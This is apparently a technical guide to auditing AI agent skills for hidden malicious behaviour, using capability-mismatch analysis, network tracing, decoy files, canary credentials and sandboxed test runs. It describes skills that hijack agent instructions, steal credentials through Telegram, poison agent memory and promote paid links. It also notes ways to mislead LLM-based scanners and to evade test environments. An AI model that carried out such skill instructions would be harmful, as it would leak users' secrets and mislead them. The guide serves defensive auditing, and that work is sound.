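Most scripts also run code that isn't in the folder. Python's standard library cannot read PDFs, so the invoice skill's script very likely imports an outside package or starts another program. The header lists only Python 3.12 and internet access. This mismatch between declared and actual behaviour is probably innocent.

A package that the script names itself is a direct dependency. The packages that it needs in turn are transitive dependencies, and there may be dozens of them. The auditor should look for package names in:

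- the import lines of each script
- `requirements.txt`, `pyproject.toml` and `package.json`
- installation commands in SKILL.md and in the scripts.

Some commands install packages without looking like installation commands. An audit on the registry skills.sh flagged a skill's test script for using npx, which can download the package it runs.

A reviewer next checks which versions of each dependency the skill accepts. In `package.json`, the entry `^2.1.0` accepts version 2.1.0 and any later release below 3.0.0, so an installation next month could bring in code that didn't exist during the audit. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies, usually with a hash of each. It works only if the installer uses it. `npm ci` installs exactly what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile doesn't match `package.json`. Python's installer,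 pip, has a mode that rejects any package without a matching hash.

Even when a skill specifies an exact package version, a hidden `.npmrc` file or an option in a pip command can point the installer to a different registry, where the same name may belong to different code. Lockfiles for npm also record a download address for each package, and the auditor should check that these addresses lead to the expected registry. Changing the registry makes sense for a company that hosts its own packages, but there is no good reason for it in an invoice skill from a stranger.

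Both npm packages and Python packages distributed as source code can include scripts that run during installation. The auditor can turn off npm's install scripts with `--ignore-scripts` and tell pip to accept only prebuilt packages with `--only-binary :all:`. Any package that fails to install under these restrictions deserves a closer look. Even with these restrictions, the auditor should install packages in the isolated environment.

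A skill can also influence dependencies that it doesn't install itself. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust Me, Import This* that a skill's text can steer a coding agent towards a package the attacker has chosen during ordinary programming tasks.

Nobody can read every transitive package for every skill. A reasonable compromise is to check each direct dependency's name, age and publisher, look up known vulnerabilities for the whole dependency list, and read in full any package that is new, obscure or written by the skill's own author. A skill with 200 dependencies for a simple task is hard to audit, which may be reason enough to choose another.

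### Behavioral Integrity Verification

After the code review, the auditor can compare the two lists. Unit 42 has automated this comparison under the name Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV). Wu, Li and Liu (2026) give the full method in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*. All three work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems.

BIV describes every skill in terms of the same 29 capabilities, divided into seven families:

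| Family | Capabilities | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Network (4) | Make web requests; open other outbound connections; accept inbound ones; download and execute | High |
| File system (7) | Read project files, sensitive files or the home folder; write files; write to sensitive places; list files; delete files | Medium |
| Process execution (4) | Run a program; run a shell command; evaluate code; evaluate code built at run time | High |
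| Environment (3) | Read one environment variable, all of them, or sensitive ones | High |
| Encoding (3) | Base64; encryption; compression | Medium |
| Credentials (3) | Read, create or transmit them | Critical |
| Instruction-level threats (5) | Override instructions; conceal actions; change the agent's identity; act silently; tell the agent to send data out | Critical |

The declared track covers the metadata and descriptions. A conventional program parses the structured fields, and a language model processes the prose. The actual track covers the code and instructions. Code analysers trace data through the scripts, and a language model checks the instructions for capabilities and manipulation. In both tracks, BIV discards any capability the model reports without a matching quotation from the skill. This limits invented findings but also removes some correct ones that the model misquoted.

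The result is two sets, D for declared capabilities and A for actual ones. The skill passes Unit 42's main test if A fits within D:

A ⊆ D

Capabilities in A but not in D are undeclared, which is the dangerous kind of mismatch. Those in D but not in A are declared but unused, often because the author copied a template. BIV separately records chains, such as reading a file, encoding it and sending it. These are necessary because the undeclared capabilities alone can understate the risk. If the script in the invoice example sent whole invoices, its only undeclared capability might be base64, which has medium severity, but an encode-and-send chain raises the skill's risk to critical.

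In the OpenClaw crawl of early 2026, BIV found 250,706 mismatches across 49,943 skills. The headline figure of 80.0% counts only skills with a mismatch that fitted the researchers' categories. Including uncategorised mismatches and counting each skill separately raises the share to 91.0%. These figures cover both kinds of mismatch, and only about 54% of the mismatches were undeclared capabilities, so the share of skills that break the main rule may be lower than 80%.

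A second program sorted 163,754 of the mismatches by probable cause, attributing 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The oversight figure includes about 8,000 ambiguous cases; without them, the split is 80.1% to 19.9%. These percentages are shares of mismatches, not of skills. BIV predicted that 8.8% of skills were malicious and that 5.0% (2,490 skills) carried a multi-stage attack chain. Most of those chains either stole a secret and sent it out, or took control of the agent's decisions and then sent data out.

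It makes sense that a high share of mismatches are oversights, since the SKILL.md format doesn't require authors to declare what a skill reads or contacts. An auditor who rejected every skill with a mismatch would reject most of the registry, so it is more practical to consider what kind of capability is undeclared. BIV labelled 10% of undeclared file-system capabilities as adversarial, compared with 37% for the network, 56% for credentials and 96% for instruction-level threats.

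The last two figures depend heavily on how the classifier works. Its first rule labels any instruction-level capability as an attempt to hijack the agent, so a figure close to 100% was almost guaranteed. Another rule treats an undeclared combination of credentials and outbound calls as credential theft. But a legitimate skill for a paid service has to read the user's key and send it to that service, and its author may have forgotten to declare this behavior.

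The researchers had two people independently review 150 mismatches without seeing the classifier's output. In the 122 cases where both reached a clear answer, the evidence supported the claimed capability between 87.7% and 97.5% of the time, depending on how one counts their disagreements. Two language models from other companies, given a different sample, upheld only 61.1% of the capability claims. Neither check tested the intent labels, so the 18.9% figure is much less certain than the finding that mismatches are common.

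Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest caution, since they confirmed fewer than 1% of the skills in their ClawHub collection as malicious, while BIV had predicted 8.8% for the same registry a few months earlier. They reviewed only the candidates from their own scanner, so their figure is a minimum. Wu and colleagues describe the skills BIV flagged as candidates for review and did not confirm them by running them.

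Because BIV never runs a skill, it can miss code that a script selects or decodes at run time. It traces data in JavaScript and shell scripts only within a single file, so a skill that reads a password in one file and sends it from another may escape the chain detection. Unit 42 adds that someone who has studied the method could write descriptions to mislead its language model.

The structured evidence can still expose dangerous code that a model judges safe. One presentation skill in the researchers' tests declared only file access but contained a line that decoded hidden text and executed it, giving an outsider control of the machine. Two Claude models judged the skill safe even when given BIV's evidence, but BIV still flagged it because a fixed rule overrides the model when the code contains certain dangerous combinations.

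BIV's most important limit for the invoice skill is that it records the type of an outbound connection but not its destination. BIV counts a request to `rates.example.com` and a request to an attacker's server as the same capability, so the auditor still has to check every address.

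## Tracing outbound network calls during a test run

The auditor can read the invoice skill's script to find the addresses written in it, but a script can assemble an address while it runs, or contact one through a dependency that nobody has read in full. To find out which addresses the skill contacts, the auditor installs it on a machine that holds nothing of value, gives the agent an ordinary task and records every connection.

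Truong-Le and colleagues had the same set of language models judge 140 skills, 80 of them malicious, with and without records from a test run. Given only the skills' contents, the system missed 26 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 benign ones. With the test-run records added, it missed 17 and wrongly flagged five. The records covered commands and file changes as well as network calls, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of tracing the calls.

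### Four levels of observation

An auditor can watch the network at four levels. The first shows which program opened a connection, the second which domain name it looked up, the third which machine it reached and how much data it sent, and the fourth what the data was.

To use the network, a program opens a socket, which is its end of a connection. The operating system tracks which process (a running copy of a program) owns each socket, and on Linux and macOS `lsof` can list them. The command `lsof -i -n -R` lists only network sockets and shows each process's parent, the process that started it. The `-n` option stops `lsof` from looking up host names, because those lookups would also appear in the record.

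The weakness of lsof is that it takes snapshots. Its manual page, *lsof(8)*, gives a default delay of 15 seconds between listings in repeat mode, and a script can send a file and close the connection in far less time than that. On Linux, strace avoids these gaps by recording a program's requests to the operating system as they happen. The auditor can start the agent under it:

```
strace -f -tt -e trace=%network,%process -o calls.log claude
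```

The `-f` option makes strace follow every process the agent starts, `-tt` adds timestamps, and the `trace` setting limits the log to network activity and the starting and stopping of processes. The log records each connection attempt, but it doesn't reliably show how much data was sent, because programs often send data with a general-purpose call that this filter omits. It also shows little of the data itself, because strace prints only the first 32 bytes of a string by default (*strace(1)*) and most programs encrypt data before sending it.

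Both tools show numeric addresses. To see names, the auditor needs the second level, the Domain Name System (DNS). Before a program connects to `rates.example.com`, it normally looks up that name's numeric address. Ordinary lookups are unencrypted, so the auditor can record them with a packet capture or by running the open-source tool mitmproxy as the test machine's DNS server. A lookup shows which machine a program was trying to reach even if the connection then failed.

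A program that already has a server's IP address doesn't need a DNS lookup to connect to it. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that fetched malware from a bare IP address. A lookup can also carry data out by itself, since the name in it can contain almost any text. The usual sign of this is a series of long, random-looking names under a single domain.

At the third level, the auditor records the traffic itself. The standard tool, tcpdump, saves a timestamped copy of every packet to a file that the auditor can open later in a graphical program such as Wireshark. On Linux, `tcpdump -i any -n -w run.pcap` covers all of the machine's network interfaces. For each exchange, the capture shows the IP addresses, the time and the number of bytes sent in each direction.

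Most of the contents will be unreadable because programs encrypt them with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. However, the opening handshake normally includes the server's name in plain text. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) calls this name perhaps the most sensitive unencrypted information in the current version of TLS. The name lets an auditor see that 500 kilobytes went to the exchange-rate service, even without being able to read them.

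When tcpdump stops, it prints how many packets the operating system dropped for lack of buffer space. If the number is above zero, the capture is incomplete. But according to *tcpdump(1)*, it also prints zero on systems that don't report this number.

To read the contents of encrypted calls, the auditor needs an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the test machine and the internet. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* explains how this works. When a program starts a TLS handshake, mitmproxy pauses the handshake and connects to the real server. It copies the names from that server's certificate, the file that proves the server's identity, into a new certificate that it signs itself. If the program trusts mitmproxy's signature, it continues as though it had reached the real server. mitmproxy can then decrypt each request, save it and forward it over a second encrypted connection.

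The auditor now has the full web address, headers and body of every request, along with the replies. The proxy normally doesn't record the name of the program that made each request, so the auditor still needs the strace log.

### Setting up the test

The arrangement below uses two virtual machines, which are simulated computers that the auditor can delete or reset.

1. Create the test machine with the same agent, in the same version, that the user has. Leave out personal files, saved passwords and browser sign-ins. The agent needs one real secret, the key for its model provider, so give it a separate key with a low spending limit and cancel the key afterwards. Canary credentials can stand in for everything else.
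2. Create a second machine as the gateway, and make it the test machine's only route to any network. Run mitmproxy and tcpdump on the gateway, where the skill's code can't easily tamper with the records.
3. On the gateway, redirect web traffic into mitmproxy and answer DNS lookups. Block all other traffic, including traffic to the auditor's home or office network, and log each blocked attempt.
4. Install mitmproxy's certificate on the test machine, then send a request from each language runtime and check that it appears on the gateway in readable form.
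5. Save a snapshot of the test machine.
6. Start the agent under strace, give it the task without the skill and save all the records.
7. Restore the snapshot and install the skill, recording the installation separately so that package downloads don't mix with the rest. Then give the agent exactly the same task.

Step 3 is needed because setting the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable to a proxy's address doesn't force programs to use the proxy. Anthropic's *Network proxy*, a guide for companies that run Claude Desktop with another firm's model service, describes a proxy setting as "routing, not enforcement". Most programs will use the proxy, but one that doesn't will bypass it if the network allows direct connections.

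The guide also covers accidental proxy bypasses. Cowork, the app's agent for general office work, runs commands in a sandboxed shell, and on Linux no proxy settings reach that shell. If the app can't download a company's automatic proxy script, it connects directly. Claude Code's background agents can also miss the proxy settings. They run under a supervisor process, which according to Anthropic inherits the environment variables of whichever terminal started it. A proxy address that the auditor set in a different terminal may never reach those agents, and no error message appears.

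A redirect at the gateway works even if the program ignores proxy settings. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* calls this transparent mode and describes an easier alternative in which the test machine connects to mitmproxy through WireGuard, a virtual private network. An auditor with only one machine can use a third mode, local capture, to intercept traffic from a program chosen by name or process ID. On Linux, local capture misses traffic from containers unless they share the host's network, and many people run agents in containers.

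Simpler set-ups still produce useful evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once in a Docker container for at most five minutes, with strace and tcpdump recording. They told the agent to treat the skill as untrusted, skip any unsafe command and note what it skipped. This is a sensible precaution for researchers who handle hundreds of malicious samples, but an auditor who wants to know what would happen to an ordinary user should give the agent an ordinary request. The agent may then run unsafe commands, which is another reason to have only fake data on the machine.

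#### Certificates for each runtime

Step 4 causes the most trouble, because some programs use the operating system's list of trusted certificates and others come with their own. The settings for Codex and Gemini CLI in this table come from Inventive HQ; most of the others are in Anthropic's and mitmproxy's documentation.

| Program | How to make it trust the proxy |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Install the certificate in the operating system, or set `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` |
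| Codex | Set `CODEX_CA_CERTIFICATE` or `SSL_CERT_FILE` |
| Gemini CLI | Install the certificate in the operating system and set `NODE_USE_SYSTEM_CA=1` |
| Node.js scripts | Set `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` |
| Python scripts | Set `SSL_CERT_FILE`, and `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` for the popular requests library |
| Java programs | Import the certificate with `keytool` |
| curl | Use the `--cacert` option |

The auditor needs both the Python row and the agent's row to test the invoice skill. If the auditor configures only Claude Code, the agent's traffic will be readable, but the script's connection to the exchange-rate service will fail, and the skill may look broken or suspicious only because the setup is incomplete.

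The mitmproxy certificate belongs only on the test machine. Each installation generates its own signing key, and anyone who obtains that key could impersonate websites to a computer that trusts the certificate.

### The run without the skill

An agent makes many connections of its own. Claude Code contacts Anthropic for model responses and sign-in, checks for updates, and may send operational data to two Datadog addresses. Before it fetches a web page, it also checks the page's domain with Anthropic, even if the user gets the model from another provider. An auditor who first sees the Datadog addresses during the skill's run could easily mistake the traffic for data theft.

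The run without the skill provides a baseline, so everything else should be the same in both runs, including the model, task wording, input files, permissions and agent settings. For example, the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` turns off the reports to Datadog, so it should be set in both runs or in neither.

Even so, the two runs will differ for reasons unrelated to the skill. An agent asked to convert dollar invoices into euros without any skill will probably write its own script, and it might take the exchange rate from a central bank in one run and a news site in the next. An address that appears only in the run with the skill is therefore a reason to investigate further. Repeating each run a few times helps separate the calls the skill causes from those the agent would make anyway, though it is unclear how many repetitions are enough. Truong-Le and colleagues ran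 each skill only once and list the unmeasured variation between runs as a limitation of their study.

Comparing only server names would miss some thefts. If a script uploads files to the script author's account with the user's own model provider, the list of servers would be identical in both runs. The auditor should also compare which process connected, how much it sent and which account key the request contained, since the difference would show up there.

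### Tying each connection to its cause

For every connection that the baseline doesn't explain, the auditor works back to the event that caused it. This requires the gateway's record, the strace log and the agent's own transcript of its tool calls, with the clocks of both machines set to the same time. For the invoice skill, an edited extract might look like this:

```
14:03:21  agent (3980)     tool call: python3 scripts/extract_rows.py invoices
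14:03:21  shell (4125)     started by 3980
14:03:21  python3 (4127)   started by 4125
14:03:22  python3 (4127)   connects to 192.0.2.10, port 443
14:03:22  gateway          192.0.2.10: request to rates.example.com
```

The time and the numeric address link the last two lines, and the process numbers link the rest. The tool call matches step 2 of SKILL.md, so the auditor can attribute the connection to the skill's script. Transparent mode makes this easier because with an explicit proxy, strace would have recorded the proxy's address for every connection instead of the real destination.

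Connections are harder to trace to a skill when the agent itself opens them, since the skill may have caused them without running any code. An instruction in SKILL.md to consult a page can lead the agent to fetch that page with its own web tool, and the URL may include data from the user's files. In the strace log, this fetch looks like the agent's normal traffic. The auditor has to find it in the transcript and then search the skill's files for the URL.

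Which process makes the network calls also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's proxy guide, the Claude Code engine fetches pages and connects to remote MCP servers itself in a coding session, while the desktop app makes those connections in chat and Cowork sessions. An auditor who monitors the same process in every product will miss some of these connections.

If no tool call matches, a hook or one of Claude Code's marked commands may have started the process, or an earlier command may have left something running in the background. The strace log usually shows which, because it records the start of each process and its parent. A script can also open a page in the user's web browser, and the connection then belongs to the browser. That would be hard to notice on a busy laptop, but nobody is browsing on the test machine, so any browser traffic needs an explanation.

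The agent's own account of events is weaker evidence than these records. When an agent wrote that it had refused to send a password, Truong-Le and colleagues didn't count this as evidence that anything had tried to send one. They looked in the skill's files for an instruction to send it. The same caution applies when an agent reports that everything went normally.

### The invoice skill's connections

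Suppose the auditor gives the agent five made-up invoices totaling 410 kilobytes (KB), two of them in dollars. The figures below, also invented, count the decrypted requests that the gateway recorded.

| Destination | Process | Sent without the skill | Sent with the skill | Declared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | Agent | 388 KB | 431 KB | Not the skill's: model provider |
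| Datadog | Agent | 6 KB | 6 KB | Not the skill's: agent's own reports |
| `rates.example.com` | python3 | 0 | 0.4 KB in two requests | Exchange rates |
| `stats.example.net` | python3 | 0 | 2.9 KB in one request | None |

The agent sent somewhat more data to its model provider with the skill, as expected, since the text of SKILL.md and the script's output became part of the conversation.

The exchange-rate service received two short requests, one for each dollar invoice. That rules out the worst possibility from the code review, that the script sends every invoice to this service as base64. Base64 makes data about a third larger, so the five invoices would have totaled roughly 547 KB. The auditor can confirm from the decrypted requests that each contains only two currency codes and a date.

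Only the request to `stats.example.net` is undeclared. At 2.9 KB, it is too small to contain the PDFs but large enough for the text of five spreadsheet rows, including suppliers' names and bank details. The auditor can't tell from the size alone what was sent, so they read the request body.

A harmless request body might list the PDF package version, the Python version and the type of operating system. Many software packages send such usage reports, and the skill's author may not know about this one. To test that explanation, the auditor can run the package without the skill. If the package sends the same report, and its documentation describes the report and how to turn it off, the only remaining problem is that the skill's author didn't mention it.

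If the body contains a supplier's name, an account number or one of the canary credentials, the auditor should reject the skill. Text the script encrypted before sending is nearly as bad, because a usage report seldom needs a second layer of encryption. If the contents remain unclear, the auditor can repeat the run with ten invoices. A report about software versions should stay about the same size, while a copy of the rows would roughly double.

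A skill may also send a permanent identifier for the user's computer. This is less serious than stealing a password, but it lets the recipient count and recognise users who never agreed to that. The auditor should tell the user about it so they can decide whether to accept it.

In June 2026, Unit 42 gave similar advice to organisations that use skills: monitor outbound traffic, check every external connection against the documentation and treat any discrepancy as a sign of risk. The advice followed the discovery of five harmful skills still available on ClawHub after the registry had introduced automatic scanning. Once the traffic has been recorded, the check takes little effort and works well for finding connections that a publisher leaves out of the documentation.

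Two of Unit 42's five cases would probably have passed this check, though. One was a skill called money-radar, which claimed to advise people on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time someone used it, the agent first downloaded a list of products from an outside address. The download command was in SKILL.md, so the connection was documented, and a plain download sends very little data. The harm was in the downloaded list, which contained about 60 products with links that earned the publisher a commission. SKILL.md required the agent to always use those links, so users received paid promotion that looked like neutral advice.

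The other skill, letssendit, contained instructions for agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. Its behaviour also largely matched its documentation. An auditor therefore has to read the replies as well as the requests, and ask whether the user would want the connection at all. Looking up a domain's history can help, since the address that money-radar used had appeared in earlier attacks.

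The opposite mistake is to treat a connection as malicious just because it contains a secret. In Truong-Le and colleagues' tests, the system classified a benign skill called research-lookup as malicious, partly because the skill read an access key and sent it to an outside server, which belonged to the service the key was for. When a request contains a key, the auditor should check whether the recipient is the company that issued it.

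### Blind spots

Some programs accept only a certificate that their author chose in advance, a practice called certificate pinning. These programs reject mitmproxy's certificate, so the gateway records a failed handshake and no contents. A runtime that the auditor forgot to configure fails in much the same way, so it is worth checking for that first.

If the program does pin its certificate, the auditor can use mitmproxy's `ignore_hosts` option to let that one server through without decryption, then repeat the run. The auditor can't read the contents of that traffic but can still see the server's name, the time and the number of bytes. The repeat run is important because a skill may stop after its first connection fails, which would hide what it does next. If the skill is a readable script, the auditor can instead remove the pinning check from a test copy. Unlike a banking app, an invoice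 script from a stranger has no obvious reason to pin its certificate, so the publisher should have to explain why it does.

Encrypted Client Hello, which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026, can hide the server's name too. A program using it encrypts the real name in the handshake and shows only the hosting provider's name. The program usually gets the key through DNS, and it can encrypt its DNS lookups as well. Jain and Hils (2024) point out in *Mitmproxy 11* that if a program encrypts both the server's name and its DNS lookups, someone who merely watches the traffic learns only an IP address, which thousands of websites may share.

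An auditor who relies on tcpdump alone could see only a connection to a large hosting company. The gateway handles the DNS lookups, so mitmproxy can remove the encryption keys from the answers, and the program then has to send the server's name unencrypted. This fails if the program has the key built in. But Rescorla and colleagues specify that when the receiving side can't decrypt the hidden name, the program must not send its data over that connection. The auditor then sees a failed connection to investigate instead of an unnoticed upload. Encrypted lookups sent over ordinary web connections also pass through mitmproxy, which can read them if the program trusts its certificate.

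Decrypting the traffic helps little when the skill has a good reason to contact the service that receives the stolen data. Unit 42 describes a group of ClawHub skills that sent private keys for cryptocurrency wallets out through the messaging service Telegram. The skills connected to Telegram's real servers, which millions of harmless programs also use. If a skill claimed to send its user alerts on Telegram, those servers would be a declared destination.

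When a skill sends messages through an outside service, the auditor needs to know whose account receives them. That information is inside the encrypted request, so a packet capture doesn't reveal it. The same applies to skills that use file storage, email or code-hosting sites. The auditor can set up a test account with the service, connect the skill to it and check that every request uses that account. A request that uses an account built into the skill's files is much more suspicious.

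Some of an agent's connections never cross the auditor's network. Some agents search the web or run code on the model provider's servers, and the gateway then records only the traffic between the agent and the provider. Claude Code's cloud sessions in Anthropic-hosted environments connect to the user's code repositories from those environments, and in a remote session over SSH, the agent's connections leave from the remote machine. The auditor should run the test in a local session and turn off any tools that run on the provider's servers. If the skill needs those tools, the transcript may list the agent's requests, but the auditor has to rely on the provider for a record of the resulting connections.

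A remote MCP server creates the same problem with a less trustworthy operator. The gateway records exactly what the agent sent to the server and what came back, but a test run shows no more about what the operator does with the data afterwards than the tool definitions do. The user should assume the operator can keep whatever the agent sends.

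## Designing test runs that trigger hidden behaviour

Even if the request to `stats.example.net` turns out to be a harmless usage report and the invoice skill passes its test run, the auditor has only seen what the skill does with five made-up invoices, on one day, on a machine that holds nothing else of interest. Malicious code called a logic bomb can behave normally until a particular trigger occurs. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) draws the lesson from ordinary malware that a program able to examine its test environment can behave differently there.

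Test runs catch few malicious skills unless the tests are based on the skill's contents. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious skills with ordinary tasks chosen without regard to their code. These runs raised no false alarms, but they caught only 8% of the malicious skills in one collection and 4% in another. Runs designed using each skill's own files caught about 95%.

### What the behaviour can depend on

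The first condition that can trigger hidden behaviour is the user's request. Li and colleagues describe a skill called Mission Control that was advertised as a read-only monitoring dashboard. It also had an optional setup script that let every user of the computer change a shared log folder. An auditor who only asked for the dashboard might never run that script.

Whether a test run triggers hidden behaviour also depends on the files on the machine. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a skill that tidies folders and has a rule to send certain settings files away "for review". In an empty test folder it only tidies, but on a real computer one of the files it sends may hold the agent's saved login.

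Some code misbehaves only after a set date or delay. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes database packages for Microsoft's .NET platform that work as advertised until August 2027 or November 2028. After that, each database operation has about a 20% chance of crashing the program. A related package for industrial controllers can crash the program as soon as it is installed, but it waits 30 to 90 minutes before silently dropping most of the commands it should write. These are ordinary libraries, but a skill's script could import something similar. A 30-minute delay would outlast the five-minute runs that Truong-Le and colleagues used, and most other researchers' runs.

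Stored memory can carry an effect from one session to the next. In the *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) experiments, the attacker first planted false information in an OpenClaw agent's memory, then triggered the harm with a later request. Planting worked in 87.5% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. A skill can also leave ordinary files behind. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) points out that a later agent may see those files but not the instructions that produced them.

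Finally, the model may not follow a malicious instruction. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated malicious skills and ran each with a request that matched its advertised purpose. They could confirm 94.5% of the skills with malicious code but only 75.8% of those that relied on instructions. The second figure includes cases in which the agent noticed the attack and refused, so the share of attacks that succeeded may be lower. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that their sandbox missed real malicious skills mostly because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. The other misses were due to missing services or timeouts.

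### Turning the reading into tests

The auditor already has a list of questions from reading the skill. Each one can become a test if the auditor writes down what might trigger the behaviour, what would then happen and which record would show it. For the invoice skill, the plan might look like this:

| Open question | Condition to create | Where the answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the script search subfolders? | A subfolder with another invoice and a decoy file | Log of opened files |
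| What does it do with files other than PDFs? | A decoy settings file beside the invoices | Log of opened files; outgoing requests |
| What happens if the exchange-rate service fails? | A stand-in that returns an error | Connections to other addresses |
| Does anything depend on the date? | A later date; a longer session | Differences from the first run |
| Does the skill leave anything behind? | A second session with an unrelated task | Changed files and memory entries |

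The strace command from the earlier test run doesn't log opened files. The auditor can add `%file` to its `trace` setting.

The request itself should stay an ordinary one, as in the first test run, such as "put these invoices in a table".

Claims in the documentation are also worth testing. Li and colleagues examined a skill called Oura Briefing, whose documentation said it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. A language model that reviewed the package accepted this claim. The researchers then put decoy files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without confirming, and the skill's script deleted the files. When they ran the same task without the skill, the files were untouched.

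#### Four matched runs

To learn whether a decoy triggers hidden behaviour, the auditor extends the earlier comparison to four runs: one with both the skill and the decoy, one with only the skill, one with only the decoy, and one with neither. If a harmful action appears only in the run with both, the skill is probably responding to the decoy.

Without decoys, the average F1 score in Li and colleagues' experiments, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 96.26% to 85.48%. Without the no-skill runs, the average false positive rate rose from 3.24% to 10%.

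Li and colleagues add only the smallest decoy that a test needs, rather than filling the machine with fake passwords. This makes the result easier to interpret and the machine look less like a trap. If the run shows that the code needs something else, the next test can supply it.

#### Services, dates and later sessions

A skill may need a mail account or a paid service that the test machine doesn't have. If the connection fails, the skill may stop, and the run will look clean. The auditor can replace the real service with a stand-in, a small program that accepts the same requests, records them and returns a plausible reply. The auditor has to guess the reply, so a stand-in won't reveal behaviour that depends on a particular message from an attacker's server.

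If the auditor sets the whole machine's clock to 2028, most websites' certificates will appear to have expired, and the agent won't be able to reach its model provider. It is easier to run the script directly, without the agent, and change the date for that process alone. Changing the date won't trigger code that waits for a set time after the program starts, so at least one session should run for a few hours. If the code is readable, searching it for date comparisons is quicker than either method.

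For the memory test, the auditor should not restore the machine's snapshot between sessions. After the invoice task, the auditor starts a new session with an unrelated request and checks whether anything from the first session influences it.

#### Refused actions and failed runs

Some malicious skills would look safe if the auditor recorded only completed actions. If the agent refuses to upload a password, nothing leaves the machine, but another model might have complied. The auditor should therefore record refused actions separately, as Truong-Le and colleagues do, and trace each one to the skill's files.

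A run can also end before it reaches the behaviour in question, perhaps because a package was missing. Li and colleagues mark such a test "unresolved" instead of counting it as clean. An auditor can then fix the setup and repeat the test. If the run still ends too early, the auditor doesn't know whether the skill has that behaviour, however many other tests it has passed.

### Canary credentials

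The most useful decoy is often a canary credential, because nobody has a legitimate reason to send it anywhere. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a test generator that creates a different string for each type of secret, ending in six random letters and digits. The generator places each string where a real secret would be, such as a project's settings file. An evaluator then searches nine output channels for every string and records the session in which each first appeared. Six random characters allow about 2.2 billion combinations, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

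These strings begin with the word "CANARY", which a model or script could recognise. For an audit, it is better to copy the format of a real key and keep the list of fakes on another machine. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) notes that the wrong prefix, length or checksum can give a fake away. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), a key made from a template can look unconvincing even when its format is valid, because it has no connection to a real organisation. A fake key for the invoice test should therefore belong to the same invented company as the invoices.

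*Caught in the Act(ivation)* also gives a formula for the chance of catching a thief. If a machine has m real credentials and k canaries, and the thief takes one at random, the chance that it is a canary is:

k / (m + k)

With one real key and four canaries, that chance is 80%, before allowing for detection errors. The formula assumes the thief can't tell the keys apart, so the chance can fall to almost zero if some clue identifies the real one. On the test machine, the real secret is the agent's key for its model provider, which is stored where a thief would expect it. The auditor should search the outgoing traffic for that key too.

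A text search can miss a canary that a script has encoded or compressed, so the search should cover decoded copies of the traffic. The log of opened files provides a second check. If a script opened the canary file and then sent encrypted data, the auditor has a strong reason to reject the skill even without finding the string.

Some canaries also raise an alarm when somebody tries to use them. The security company Thinkst runs a free service that creates access keys for Amazon's cloud with no permissions. According to Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022), the alert includes the caller's address and the operation attempted. An alert can reveal a theft even if the key left through a channel that the auditor couldn't read. But the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the key wasn't stolen. Alerts take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive, according to Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys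 Canarytoken*, and a thief may not try the key for weeks, if ever. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser also warns in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* that researchers have catalogued ways to recognise the keys that Thinkst hosts.

### Runtime Skill Audit

Lan and Xiao, of Johns Hopkins University, automated much of this process in June 2026. Their system, Runtime Skill Audit (RSA), tests skills for OpenClaw in four stages:

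1. **Profiling.** A language model reads the skill, with findings from a static scanner, and infers which of the agent's tools the skill may use. It records the skill's apparent purpose, the sensitive data it could reach and any known attack patterns that might apply. It doesn't decide yet whether the skill is malicious.
2. **Targeted tasks.** RSA writes requests that a real user might make and that would exercise the risky parts of the skill. Each task also lists the files and folders that must exist, and settings such as a time limit and network access.
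3. **Sandboxed execution.** The agent performs each task in isolation, with only this skill enabled. RSA prepares the files, fake credentials and stored memory beforehand, and uses stand-ins for missing programs, such as a fake Gmail command. If a run fails too early, another model diagnoses the problem and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
4. **Judgement.** A model examines the record of tool calls, opened files, network requests and refusals, and cites specific events for its verdict.

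The four verdicts separate what the skill contains from what happened in the run:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Benign executed | The agent finished the task with no harmful side effects |
| Harmful blocked | The agent found harmful behaviour and refused to carry it out |
| Harmful executed | The record contains harmful actions |
| Uncertain | The record is incomplete or doesn't support a confident answer |

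Lan and Xiao illustrate "harmful blocked" with a skill that claimed to tidy up report notes. The agent read the skill's scripts during the task and found one that could send the agent's saved login to an outside server if the notes contained certain words. It refused to run the script, so RSA recorded no network request but still classed the skill as malicious. Because that verdict came from the agent reading code during the run, a "harmful blocked" verdict is weaker evidence that RSA can catch code the agent can't understand.

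#### Results

The researchers tested RSA and several static scanners on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills:

| Method | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, general rules | 0% | 2% | 49% |
| ClawScan | 2% | 6% | 48% |
| Semgrep, custom rules | 34% | 0% | 67% |
| Aguara | 64% | 14% | 75% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% | 77% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 98% | 90% | 54% |
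| RSA | 88% | 8% | 90% |

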